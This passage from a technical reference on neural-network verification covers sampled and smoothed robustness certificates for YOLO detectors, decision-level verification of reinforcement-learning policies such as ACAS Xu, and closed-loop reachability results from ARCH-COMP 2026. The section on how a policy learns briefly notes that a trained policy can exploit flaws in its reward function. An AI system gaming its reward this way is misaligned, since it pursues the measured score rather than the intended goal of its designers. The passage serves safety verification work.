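The nearest output in a sample is a poor estimate of this distance, because in a space with so many dimensions even a large sample may contain nothing close to y. The method therefore uses a cautious formula. If the nearest of 2,000 sampled outputs is at distance b from y and the farthest at distance a, it removes a ball of radius

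(b − C(a − b)) / (1 + 2C),

or nothing if this is negative. The constant C comes from measuring how the distances between real outputs vary. With b = 10, a = 12 and C = 2, the radius is only 1.2. Even this ball may contain some real outputs, but with high confidence they come from at most a share α of the altered copies.

The full theorem adds up the possible errors. If the method returns SAFE after at most T refinements, the detector finds the object in more than a share

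1 − (1 + T)α

of altered copies, with a confidence of at least

1 − β − T(β + 2(1 − γ)ᴷ).

Here K = 2,000 is the number of copies used to measure the distance to y, and γ = 0.005 is a setting of that step. The experiments use one refinement, so both numbers are about 98%. The total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples, because step 3 can reuse samples from step 1 to compute C.

The theorem covers only SAFE results. The algorithm returns UNSAFE when the refinements run out, or when y seems close enough to a real output. In the car example, it could return UNSAFE for a car that the detector always finds. An UNSAFE result therefore often means what this reference calls UNKNOWN.

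Each guarantee also covers only one object. For an image with five certified objects, the errors could add up, so the theorem guarantees only that the detector finds all five in about 90% of copies, with about 90% confidence.

### Results on eight YOLO networks

Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, and two versions of YOLOv3. They used 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with 527 labelled objects. Each pixel value could change by up to one or two brightness levels. The method took about 43 to 147 seconds, depending on the network, on a server with eight graphics processors.

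To check the certificates, they ran the detector on a million randomly perturbed copies for each object. With the largest YOLO11 network, noise of one level and τ = 0.5, the detector found 390 objects in every copy and missed the other 137 at least once. Doubling the noise raised the number of missed objects only to 148, so the detector probably misses most of the 137 even without noise.

The method certified about 370 of the 390 objects that passed the million-copy test and about four of the 137 that failed it. Those four certificates may still be correct, because the guarantee allows the detector to miss an object in up to 2% of copies, while the test counted a single miss in a million as a failure. Across all eight networks and both noise levels, the method certified between 85% and 97% of the objects that passed. The refinement step raised the guaranteed IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average.

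The same framework can check for false detections, which the worst-case proofs for a single top-scoring box do not cover. Liu and colleagues tried this on ten images with three kinds of noise, and every certificate agreed with the random tests. The sample is too small to show much about reliability.

They also compared their guaranteed IoU with the lowest IoU that a gradient-based attack could find. The mean absolute difference was between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on the network and settings. For a baseline that bounds the IoU from a million samples, the difference was 0.47 to 0.62, so they conclude that their bounds are more accurate. Their object-by-object plot for the largest YOLO11 network also shows their bounds staying closer to the attack's results than the baseline's.

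The meaning of such a gap depends on its direction, which an average of absolute differences does not show. If the guaranteed IoU is below the attack's result, the bound could be valid but loose. If it is above, that would mean the attack found an altered image for which the bound is false. An attack can push the IoU far below a bound estimated from random samples, because the samples rarely include the worst input.

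### What a 98% guarantee leaves out

Such a result would not contradict the theorem, which allows violating inputs as long as they are rare under the chosen distribution. An attacker can search for those rare inputs.

Deliberate changes to an image can move a score much further than random ones. Suppose a score depends linearly and equally strongly on each of the 1,228,800 values in a 640 × 640 colour image. An attacker can change every value by ε in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 1,228,800ε. Independent random changes mostly cancel out, and their typical total (one standard deviation) is 640ε. The attack moves the score 1,920 times as far, and no realistic number of random samples would come close to it.

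The same reasoning applies to natural changes that affect many pixels at once. If a cloud darkens the whole image by one brightness level, every value changes in the same direction, which almost never happens with independent noise. The theorem holds for any distribution that can be sampled independently, so a user could sample lighting changes instead. But the result would then cover only those changes, in the proportions the user chose.

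Even for the right distribution, 98% may be too low. If a camera takes 30 images per second of an unchanging scene, each with fresh noise, a 2% failure rate means one miss every 1.7 seconds on average. The number of samples grows at least in proportion to 1/α, so a guarantee of at most one miss in a million would take several million runs of the detector.

Brückner and colleagues call these certificates unsound, which is correct by the worst-case standard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot give deterministic guarantees, but argue that high-probability robustness to common disturbances such as sensor noise is enough for practical use. They add that requiring robustness to every change often greatly reduces accuracy.

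### Median smoothing

An older method gives a guarantee against every small change to an image, but for a modified detector. In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Curry and colleagues presented what they believed was the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each, and returns the median of each box coordinate.

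Randomised smoothing of classifiers, described in the section on cascades, counts votes. Box coordinates need a different rule, and averaging them works badly because a single extreme value can distort the mean. If the detector places the left side of a box at 10, 11, 11, 12 and 200 on five noisy copies of an image, the mean is 48.8 but the median is 11.

The guarantee limits how far the median can move. Let f(x) be one coordinate, G normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and h_p(x) the value that f(x + G) stays at or below with probability p. The smoothed detector returns the median, h_½(x). For every change δ with ‖δ‖ < R,

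h_q(x) ≤ h_½(x + δ) ≤ h_p(x), where q = Φ(−R/σ) and p = Φ(R/σ),

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

To derive the upper limit, let t = h_p(x) and let S be the set of images for which f is at most t. The noisy image x + G lies in S with probability at least Φ(R/σ). Changing x to x + δ shifts every noisy image by less than R, which may move some of them out of S.

For a given starting probability, S loses the most probability when it is everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. With a starting probability of Φ(R/σ), the boundary is at distance R from x. Even a shift of R only brings the centre of the cloud to the boundary, which leaves half the cloud in S. So at least half of the noisy copies of x + δ still give a coordinate of at most t, and their median is at most t. The lower limit follows in the same way.

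Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and R = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for the left side of a box are 10 and 12, no change smaller than 0.36 can move the smoothed left side outside that range. The method then takes the lowest IoU over the 16 corners of the four ranges, as Cohen and colleagues later did for runways.

NMS needs no separate analysis, because f can include the whole detector. But a detector returns a list of varying length, and the method must match boxes across copies. If a dog is detected in only some copies, its box can shift the position of every later one. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by class and by location in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort each group by position. They also remove much of the noise with a separate network before running the detector.

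With 2,000 noisy copies per image, the average precision of YOLOv3 on COCO fell from 48.7% to 31.9%. Its certified average precision, a lower limit that holds under any allowed change, was 4.2%. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN started out more accurate, but their certified average precision was only 1.5% and 1.7%.

These figures are low mainly because the certificate has to allow for every extra box that a change might produce, which lowers precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct. In a test on 500 images that counted only boxes with an objectness score of at least 0.8, the smoothed detector's precision fell from 89.3% to a certified 28.9%. The share of objects it found fell less, from 16.1% to a certified 9.1%.

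The detector's true robustness may be much higher than the certified bounds. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues take as evidence that their bounds are loose. However, the attack ran for only 20 steps and estimated each step from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might cause the detector to miss more objects.

*Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies the method to networks that score image quality. In a 2026 overview of certified detection, Lébé and colleagues still call it attractive because it covers both boxes and classes.

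Liu and colleagues compared smoothing with their own method on 50 COCO images and found that their method's results differed slightly less from the IoU under attack, for example by 0.42 rather than 0.44. They also calculate that smoothing would need about 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255. That figure assumes noise with a standard deviation of only a sixth of the radius, which requires estimating a percentile that only about one sample in a billion exceeds. With the ratio of noise to radius that Chiang and colleagues chose, 2,000 samples are enough. The main drawback of smoothing is that larger noise reduces accuracy.

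### Worst-case, sampled and smoothed guarantees

The three approaches support different claims, so their success rates are not comparable. The table lists the approaches, with the method from the previous section as the worst-case example.

| | Worst-case: Brückner and colleagues | Sampled: Liu and colleagues | Smoothed: Chiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Every brightness, contrast or blur change up to a limit | At least 98% of random changes from a chosen distribution | Every change with ‖δ‖ below 0.36 |
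| Detector covered | The network itself, built with average pooling | The original network | The smoothed detector, including the noise-removing network |
| Duplicate removal | Replaced by choosing the highest-scoring box | Checked over the estimated ranges | Included in the smoothed function |
| Chance of a false certificate from sampling | None | Up to 2% per object | Up to 0.001% per estimated limit |
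| Largest scale tested | 128 × 128 images with one object | Full-size YOLO11 with several objects | Full-size YOLOv3 with several objects |
| Detector runs per image in use | 1 | 1 | 2,000 |

The last row shows a serious obstacle to using smoothing in a vehicle or aircraft. Liu and colleagues run their 37,000 samples once, before deployment, but a smoothed detector needs 2,000 runs for every new image. Using the original detector instead would save time but lose the guarantee.

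Sampling can also be combined with worst-case checks. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample inputs to a classifier and test local robustness around each one, rather than only the classifier's answer at that point. This gives a probabilistic guarantee about the classifier as a whole. Liu and colleagues consider a similar combination for detectors an interesting direction. If the local test were a worst-case verifier, the combination would still face the memory problem that led them to use sampling.

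## Reinforcement-learning policies checked one decision at a time

A reinforcement-learning policy chooses actions, such as steering a robot or firing a spacecraft's engine. Each choice takes a single run of a network, so existing verifiers can check it. But a policy makes many choices in a row, and each one affects what the policy observes next.

### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A robot might receive 10 for reaching its goal, −100 for hitting a wall and −1 for every step. The agent's policy maps each state to an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole run.

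The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. With γ = 0.9, a crash ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. In the policies discussed here, a neural network takes the state and returns one score per action, and the agent takes the action with the best score.

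A large penalty for crashing does not guarantee that the trained policy never crashes. Training visits only some of the possible states. A policy can also exploit flaws in the reward function (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). The methods in this section examine the network after training, and their queries do not use the reward.

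### A decision as a verification query

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that navigates with distance sensors. Its network scores three actions: forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂). When there is an obstacle directly ahead, the robot must not choose "forward", even if the sensor readings are slightly wrong. The input set contains every reading within the noise limit, and the property is

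max(y₁, y₂) − y₀ > 0 for every reading in the set.

Suppose a policy's score for "forward" is twice the distance ahead, and its score for each turn is the free distance on that side. Both side sensors read 0.6 metres, and every reading may be off by up to 0.05 metres. The higher turn score is then between 0.55 and 0.65. The table shows what a verifier can conclude for three readings of the distance ahead, all short enough that the robot should turn.

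| Reading ahead | Score for "forward" | Margin of the better turn | Conclusion from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.35 | Safe |
| 0.3 m | 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.15 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| 0.4 m | 0.7 to 0.9 | −0.35 to −0.05 | Unsafe for every reading in the set |

The same reasoning works for any over-approximated set of outputs, meaning a set that contains every output the network can produce for the given inputs and possibly others:

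- If the set contains no unsafe output, the policy is safe for all the inputs.
- If every output in the set is unsafe, the policy errs for all the inputs.
- If the set contains both safe and unsafe outputs, the result is undecided, because the network may never produce the unsafe ones.

If a case is undecided, the verifier can split the input set or look for a counterexample. At 0.3 metres it would find one, since true distances of 0.35 ahead and 0.55 on both sides give a margin of 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15.

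Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, distinguish all three cases. The survey's Definition 2 reports a violation if and only if the whole output set is unsafe. Read literally, it would find no violation at 0.3 metres, although the robot drives forward for some of those readings. The survey's Definition 1 avoids this problem by asking whether any input in the set leads to an unsafe output. (Its navigation example also needs a correction, because it gives max(y₁, y₂) > y₀ as the unsafe condition, when this is the safe one.)

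The property is weaker than local robustness. At 0.2 metres, noise can make the robot switch between left and right, which violates local robustness but is harmless here. A verifier that compares "forward" with only one turn at a time may fail to prove that a safe policy is safe, because only the left turn may score higher than "forward" for some readings, and only the right turn for others. One remedy is to add a layer to the network that computes the higher of the two turn scores, using max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

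### The aircraft networks that became the standard test

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Reluplex was first tested, remains a standard benchmark for such queries. It gives an aircraft one of five advisories about an approaching aircraft, the intruder: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the system chooses among 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network receives the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

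These networks were trained to approximate a table of scores, not by trial and error. The system's designers produced the table by modelling encounters as a Markov decision process and solving it with dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each action from the values of the states that can follow it. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while the 45 networks need about 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes the training and reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulations. ACAS Xu therefore tests verifiers on networks that make decisions, but not on the irregularities that trial-and-error training may produce.

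One common property requires that when an intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest of the five. The lowest score wins in these networks, so the property forbids rating "clear of conflict" as the worst advice. It fails on 34 of the 45 networks.

### Which tools cope with learned policies

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares verifiers on an ACAS Xu property and on policies for three control tasks:

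- In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it.
- In LunarLander, it chooses among four engine commands to land a spacecraft.
- In Dubins Rejoin, it steers an aircraft into formation with another, choosing one of four settings for each of two controls.

Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed on the control tasks. Bound-propagation tools outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. According to the survey, α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox for the Julia programming language, scaled particularly well.

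Speed matters because each query covers only a small neighbourhood of one state. Checking a policy around 1,000 states takes 1,000 queries, so a tool that is ten seconds slower per query adds almost three hours. The survey still recommends exact solvers for debugging because they return a concrete state where the policy fails. However, α,β-CROWN also searches for counterexamples, so this advantage is limited.

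The comparison covers fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions under sensor noise. The ranking may differ for policies that output a continuous value, such as a steering angle, or that process camera images.

### Finding all the states where a policy errs

A counterexample shows that a policy can fail but not how often. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent with a known violation might violate the property almost always or only in extremely rare cases. Enumeration instead looks for the whole set of violating states,

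Γ = {x in X : f(x) is unsafe},

where X is the input set and f the policy's network. Mathematicians call Γ the preimage of the unsafe outputs. Developers can use it to collect more training data where the policy fails, or to override the policy in those states. Its share of the input set, the violation rate, also lets them compare two policies that both fail an ordinary query.

The navigation policy above gives a simple example. Fix both side distances at 0.6 metres and let the distance ahead range from 0 to 0.5. The policy wrongly chooses "forward" from 0.3 metres upwards, so the violation rate is 40%. To find this region, a program can keep halving any interval that contains both safe and unsafe states:

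1. It splits [0, 0.5]. The policy is safe throughout [0, 0.25], while [0.25, 0.5] is mixed.
2. It splits [0.25, 0.5]. The policy is unsafe throughout [0.375, 0.5], while [0.25, 0.375] is mixed.
3. It splits [0.25, 0.375]. The policy is unsafe throughout [0.3125, 0.375], while [0.25, 0.3125] is mixed.

The program has now found 94% of the unsafe region. With one input, only one mixed interval remains after each split, but with five inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe states can pass through a huge number of boxes, each of which needs its own queries.

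*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the violations is #P-complete when the inputs have limited precision. The class #P contains problems of counting the solutions to NP problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network, as described in the first section, and matches each satisfying assignment to one violating input. A program that counts violations could therefore count satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Enumerating the violations is #P-hard because a complete description of the violating set also gives the count. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an approximate count to within a constant factor.

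Exact counting is slow even on small networks. It took between three and four hours with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and did not finish in 24 hours with five inputs. CountingProVe, a randomised method from the same paper, gives a range instead of an exact count. For one ACAS Xu network, it estimated in four hours, with a stated confidence of at least 99%, that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs violate the property about distant, slow intruders.

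### Exact, guaranteed and sampled enumeration

Exact enumeration computes the violating part of every region where the network is linear. There can be exponentially many of these regions, so faster methods compute an approximation.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses CROWN's lower bound on a margin, which is a linear function of the input. The states where that bound is positive form a region with flat sides, and every state in it provably has the required output. PREMAP splits the input set and adjusts the bounds to make these regions as large as possible. It can also produce an outer approximation, which is guaranteed to contain every state with that output.

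ε-ProVe, the method in the paper on enumerating safe regions, splits the input set into boxes but judges each box from sampled outputs. If all the samples agree, it accepts the box. RF-ProVe, by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, first trains many small decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs. Each tree divides the input set into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes whose training samples all have the required output, then checks any box with too few samples by drawing new ones.

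To show with confidence 1 − δ that at least a share R of a box has the required output, the method needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

samples, all with that output. The experiments use δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, so n is 1,379. The formula follows from the same argument that gave 459 samples for the YOLO detectors. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so it is lower for a result made up of many boxes.

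The table compares the methods on Dubins Rejoin and VCAS. VCAS is a set of nine networks for vertical collision avoidance, based on one of the two simplified open-source systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Coverage is the estimated share of the true set that a method found, and error is the share of its result that lies outside that set.

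| Task and method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS, PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS, ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS, RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins Rejoin, PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins Rejoin, ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins Rejoin, RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

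On VCAS, PREMAP ran roughly 500 times faster than exact enumeration by leaving out about a tenth of the set, and it introduced no error. RF-ProVe also allowed a small error, which made it another 40 times faster. On LunarLander, RF-ProVe took 59 seconds and ε-ProVe took 12, but RF-ProVe needed only 42 boxes instead of 440.

PREMAP missed the 90% target on Dubins Rejoin. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, it reached a target of 75% with a limit of 1,000 splitting rounds. It produced 1,002 regions in the later comparison, so the same limit may have stopped it. The Dubins Rejoin network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, while the CartPole and LunarLander networks have two of 64.

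The survey describes these results as coverage of the unsafe states. The original experiments, however, enumerated the states where a network scores one particular output highest (or, for Dubins Rejoin, one output in each of two groups), whether or not choosing that output is a mistake. The calculation is the same for unsafe actions, but the numbers do not measure how often these policies err.

Which kind of error matters depends on how a developer uses the result. If a robot overrides its policy inside an enumerated unsafe region, an error of 0.06% causes a few unnecessary overrides, but coverage of 90.5% leaves almost a tenth of the unsafe states unprotected. PREMAP's inner approximation has zero error but also misses some unsafe states. An outer approximation is better here because it includes them all. On VCAS, PREMAP took about a second to compute an outer approximation that was only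 about 4% larger than the true set.

The situation reverses if the robot uses its policy only inside an enumerated safe region. Leaving some safe states out of the region only makes the robot too cautious, but if the region includes even a few unsafe states, the robot will use the policy there too.

### Why safe decisions can still end in a crash

Consider a robot that turns whenever the obstacle ahead is less than 0.5 metres away and otherwise accelerates. A verifier could prove that it never chooses "forward" within 0.5 metres of an obstacle. Suppose the robot starts at rest, 2.7 metres from a wall, and each "forward" action increases the distance it covers per step by 0.2 metres.

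| Step | Distance to the wall before the step | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 2.1 m | 0.6 m |
| 4 | 1.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 5 | 0.7 m | Hits the wall (would cover 1.0 m) |

Every decision satisfies the property, but together the decisions build up too much speed and the robot crashes. A property that prevents this crash must account for the robot's speed and how quickly it can stop, and the policy network alone contains no model of either.

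Checking more states does not help if they are not the ones the policy reaches. Suppose a person drives a robot down the middle of a corridor two metres wide, and a verifier proves that the policy never turns sharply at any of 10,000 recorded states. When the policy drives, it drifts one centimetre to the left at each step and reaches the wall after 100 steps, passing through states that the human driver never visited. The survey by Marzari and colleagues makes the general point that a policy affects which states it encounters, so a policy that is locally robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors accumulate.

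A violation rate weights all states in the input set equally, so it is not the probability of failure in use. If a policy errs in 1% of these states, its own actions may keep it away from them or lead it into one of them on every run.

ACAS Xu is a realistic example of the problem. One of its standard properties requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but a turn that comes too late or goes the wrong way can still satisfy it. Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft, working backwards from possible collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, they usually needed less than a minute to find a near collision, defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude.

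In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In 1.5 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions. When the vertical separation was still closing, the average was 0.07. They proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before running the networks.

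Another near collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, which happened just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the intruder is directly behind, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. A local robustness query would not reveal the problem, because a small ε-ball around an angle near −180 degrees contains no angle near 180.

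## A policy and its environment over a fixed number of steps

To prove that a robot never hits a wall, a verifier needs a model of how the robot moves. The policy and its environment together form a closed loop. At each step, the policy π turns the current state into an action, and the environment f turns the state and the action into the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

A proof starts from a set X₀ of possible initial states. The reachable set at step t contains every state the loop can be in after t steps from a state in X₀. If none of the reachable sets up to step T contains an unsafe state, every run is safe for T steps. Computing these sets exactly is usually infeasible, so verifiers over-approximate them. If an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe states, the result is UNKNOWN.

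Training a policy requires only a simulator that produces the next state, whereas this kind of proof requires equations for f. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + c + ωₜ,

where uₜ is the action, A and B are known matrices, c is a known constant and ωₜ is a disturbance such as wind. The policy receives measurements of the state with an error νₜ. Nobody has to know how likely each disturbance or measurement error is, but the user must supply limits that they never exceed. Everett and colleagues also extend the method to environments with polynomial equations.

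### How bounds lose the link between state and action

In a simple example, the state is a single number x, the environment is x′ = x + u and the policy is u = −0.5x. Each step halves x, so from any start in [−1, 1] the state moves steadily towards zero.

A verifier that bounds the policy separately computes the range [−0.5, 0.5] for u. Adding this range to that of x gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, and repeating the calculation widens the interval by half at every step.

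| Step | True reachable set | Set from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.38 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.59 |

After five steps, the computed interval is 243 times too wide because the bounds combine x = 1 with u = 0.5, an action the policy takes only at x = −1. These bounds could not even prove that the state stays between −2 and 2.

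Everett and colleagues avoid this by using CROWN's linear bounds on the policy before they collapse the action to a range. Suppose a network only approximates the policy above, and CROWN shows that

−0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1.

Adding x to every part gives 0.5x − 0.1 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x + 0.1. The reachable set shrinks from ±1 to ±0.6, then ±0.4, then ±0.3, and approaches ±0.2. With several state variables and actions, the method bounds each state variable separately, using the upper line for actions that increase the variable and the lower line for actions that decrease it.

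Real motors have limits, which the policy's network may ignore. Everett and colleagues add the limits to the network as two extra ReLU layers. For an action between l and h, these compute

h − ReLU((h − l) − ReLU(u − l)),

which returns u within the limits and the nearest limit otherwise.

### Keeping the link over several steps

These linear bounds preserve the connection between state and action within one step. If the verifier then stores the result as a box, with a separate range for each state variable, it loses the connections between the variables. The rotating square in the section on recurrent networks has the same problem. A swinging pendulum has a similar one, because its angle and speed change together.

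*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to cover T steps. One repeats the one-step calculation T times, while the other joins T copies of the loop and bounds them together. The joint calculation can trace a later state back to the starting state but must handle T times as many layers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains the step-by-step version for the library behind α,β-CROWN, which treats the policy and the environment as one computation.

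Taylor models keep the connection to the starting state more compactly. Each one is a polynomial in that state plus an interval for the remaining error. In the example with the approximate policy, if the starting state is s, the state after one step is 0.5s plus an error of at most 0.1, and after two steps it is 0.25s plus an error of at most 0.15. With several variables, each has its own polynomial in the same starting values, which preserves information about how they vary together.

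The polynomials also handle curved functions. For angles between −1 and 1 radian, θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by at most 0.0083, while the straight line θ is off by up to 0.16. The verifiers Verisig 2.0 and POLAR use Taylor models for both the policy network and the environment. Newer tools often combine Taylor models with other bounds for the network.

A verifier can also split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. Splitting [−1, 1] into 20 equal pieces tightens even the crude separate bounds after five steps from ±7.59 to ±0.41. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. For example, 20 pieces in each of four dimensions make 160,000. One method in Everett and colleagues' paper therefore simulates random runs first and keeps splitting the piece whose bounds extend furthest beyond those runs.

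Their linear bounds are looser than those of the best earlier method but much faster to compute, and they use some of the saved time for splitting, which tightens the bounds. In their experiments, the combination reduced the excess size of the sets by a factor of five and took 150 times less computation. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables. Marzari and colleagues point out, however, that the sets from such methods become looser as the number of steps increases.

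### The 2026 competition for closed loops

The tools for closed loops have their own annual comparison, a category of the ARCH competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds for the policy with Taylor models for the environment.
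- JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the policy with Taylor models for the environment.
- immrax uses intervals or polytopes (shapes with flat sides) together with CROWN.

In most benchmarks, the policy acts at fixed intervals and holds each action until the next decision, while the environment changes continuously. A decision is one run of the policy network. The table lists 11 of the 12 benchmarks.

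| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Decisions | Proved by | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four | |
| Cart on a spring, staying in a safe region | 4 | 20 s | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | |
| Cart on a spring, reaching a target (two policies) | 4 | 5 s | 10 | All four | |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | |
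| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | 1 s | 20 | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | CORA: UNKNOWN |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" policy | 4 | 0.4 s | 20 | None | Three tools found a violation |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | None | Three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | immrax: contradictory report |
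| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach: UNKNOWN |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | None | CORA, JuliaReach: UNKNOWN |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 6 s | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach failed |
| Navigation, robust policy | 4 | 6 s | 30 | All four | |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | None for the full starting set | CORA proved a smaller set |

The two double-pendulum policies have different requirements, so the violation doesn't show that the "more robust" policy is worse. For attitude control, immrax's results table lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

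The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a benchmark is to verify. CORA proved the quadrotor benchmark, which has 12 variables, in 33 seconds. It proved CartPole, which has four, only after each variable's starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, leaving less than 3% of the starting set by volume. CartPole requires 500 decisions, ten times as many as the quadrotor, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the bounds looser.

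The docking benchmark limits the spacecraft's speed, with a higher limit at greater distances. Sasaki and colleagues attribute its difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The small safety margin probably contributes too, since at the closest starting point the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities. CORA's sets also grew very rapidly although simulated runs looked stable, so part of the difficulty comes from how loose the computed bounds are.

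Some proofs required splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. The tool can use graphics processors, but the published specification of the test server lists none, so it may be faster on hardware that has them.

Training can make splitting less necessary. The robust navigation policy was trained on sets of states rather than individual states. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, while the standard policy took 412 seconds and repeated splitting. Training on sets resembles certified training for classifiers.

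The four tools solved essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025, on the same benchmarks. JuliaReach cut its time on the less robust double-pendulum policy from 40 minutes to 14. No tool reported a proof based on simulation alone. To find violations, CORA simulates random runs and then uses guaranteed bounds to recompute any run that appears to violate the specification, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

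### When the verdict depends on the environment model

The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a closed-loop version of vertical collision avoidance. Nine small networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next. The aircraft must avoid a near collision at each of the next ten steps, one second apart. The pilot can usually respond to a new advisory with any of three accelerations, so the full requirement covers up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of responses.

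Tools that could not handle every acceleration the pilot might choose used a simplified pilot. One version always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested both versions.

| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | "Worst" acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
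| −25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

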